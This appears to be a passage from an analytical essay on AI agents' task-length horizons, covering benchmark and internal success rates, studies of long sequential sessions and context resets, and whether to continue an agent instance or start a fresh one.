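| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

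The rates rose quickly but are far below what we would expect from a model with a horizon of a working week, or 40 hours. On the illustrative curve above, such a model would complete 87% of six-hour tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

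These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability instead of using METR's measurements for the same models. Employees may also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, which a benchmark would leave out. And an agent that needs even one question answered doesn't count as finishing "without human help". Still, a factor of 33 is big enough that a gap would remain even after large corrections.

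An agent's success evidently also depends on things other than whether software can check its answer, such as how much it must know about a company's systems. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models for users, even though code is usually easier to test than a judgement about a training run.

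In an earlier report in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Of the four jobs that long research requires, choosing what to do next is the one the company has delegated least.

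### Whether more time gets used

Extra time helps only if an instance uses it to test and revise its work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

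An instance with those habits could spend a week elaborating on its first idea. If it can't tell which of its findings are important, its notes will also preserve the wrong ones. But Epoch measured the quality of finished work and did not vary how much time the models had, so the results don't show where more time stops helping. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

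*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a more direct test of long sessions by Romain Froger and colleagues (2026). They gave agents one task after another from two standard sets, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, without clearing the conversation, memory or files. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as old context and earlier mistakes accumulated.

Training on sequences of tasks made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. So at least part of the problem comes from training models on one short task at a time, and developers may be able to fix it. A series of tasks is also a harder test of how agents handle leftover context than one long problem, because context from one task may be irrelevant to the next, while a lemma from early in a long proof may be needed later.

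*LongDS-Bench* (2026) comes closest to measuring the value of a fresh start. Agents analysed data over many rounds of questions, and at one point the experimenters reset the environment that held an agent's accumulated code and results. Agents that had been doing badly improved afterwards, while those that had been doing well got worse. This makes sense, since a reset removes useful code and results as well as flawed ones.

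However, the experiment grouped tasks by the agents' scores without a reset on the same questions it then used for the comparison. Luck will have contributed to some of the low and high scores, so a second run would move both groups toward the average even if the reset did nothing. A fairer version would group the tasks by their scores before the reset. The benchmark's other finding, that agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per question late in a task than early on, doesn't have this problem. The paper suggests that agents explored and checked less because they relied on what they had already built. If so, early mistakes would become harder to notice.

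### Continuing or starting afresh

The reason to continue with the same instance is strongest when later steps depend on earlier ones that something outside the model has checked. If an instance has used two million tokens to prove ten lemmas, a fresh instance without them would have to repeat much of that work. But when no one can test an approach, an instance's notes after two million tokens may mostly reflect its commitment to that approach.

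A developer can often give a new instance the problem, the checked results and the exact conditions under which each method failed, but withhold the old instance's opinion of what will work until the new one has formed its own plan. This resembles the advice for a mathematician returning after a long break, and neither has been tested.

Starting afresh also has a limit, because the new instance has the same weights. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting would have helped only with the mixed third. If the chance of success on those tasks were 30% per run, at least one of six separate attempts would succeed 88% of the time. On the tasks GPT-5 always failed, six more attempts would probably have failed too, and solving them would have required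 a different model, a hint or a new tool.

A developer can test whether to continue with an old instance or start a fresh one by copying the project's files partway through and giving the old instance and some fresh ones the same number of tokens. If a fresh one gets further, the old one has passed its useful duration. A proof checker can often show which got further, though a failed approach can also be progress. On a problem without an exact check, an expert has to judge, and should do so after hours or a few days of work rather than at the end of the run.
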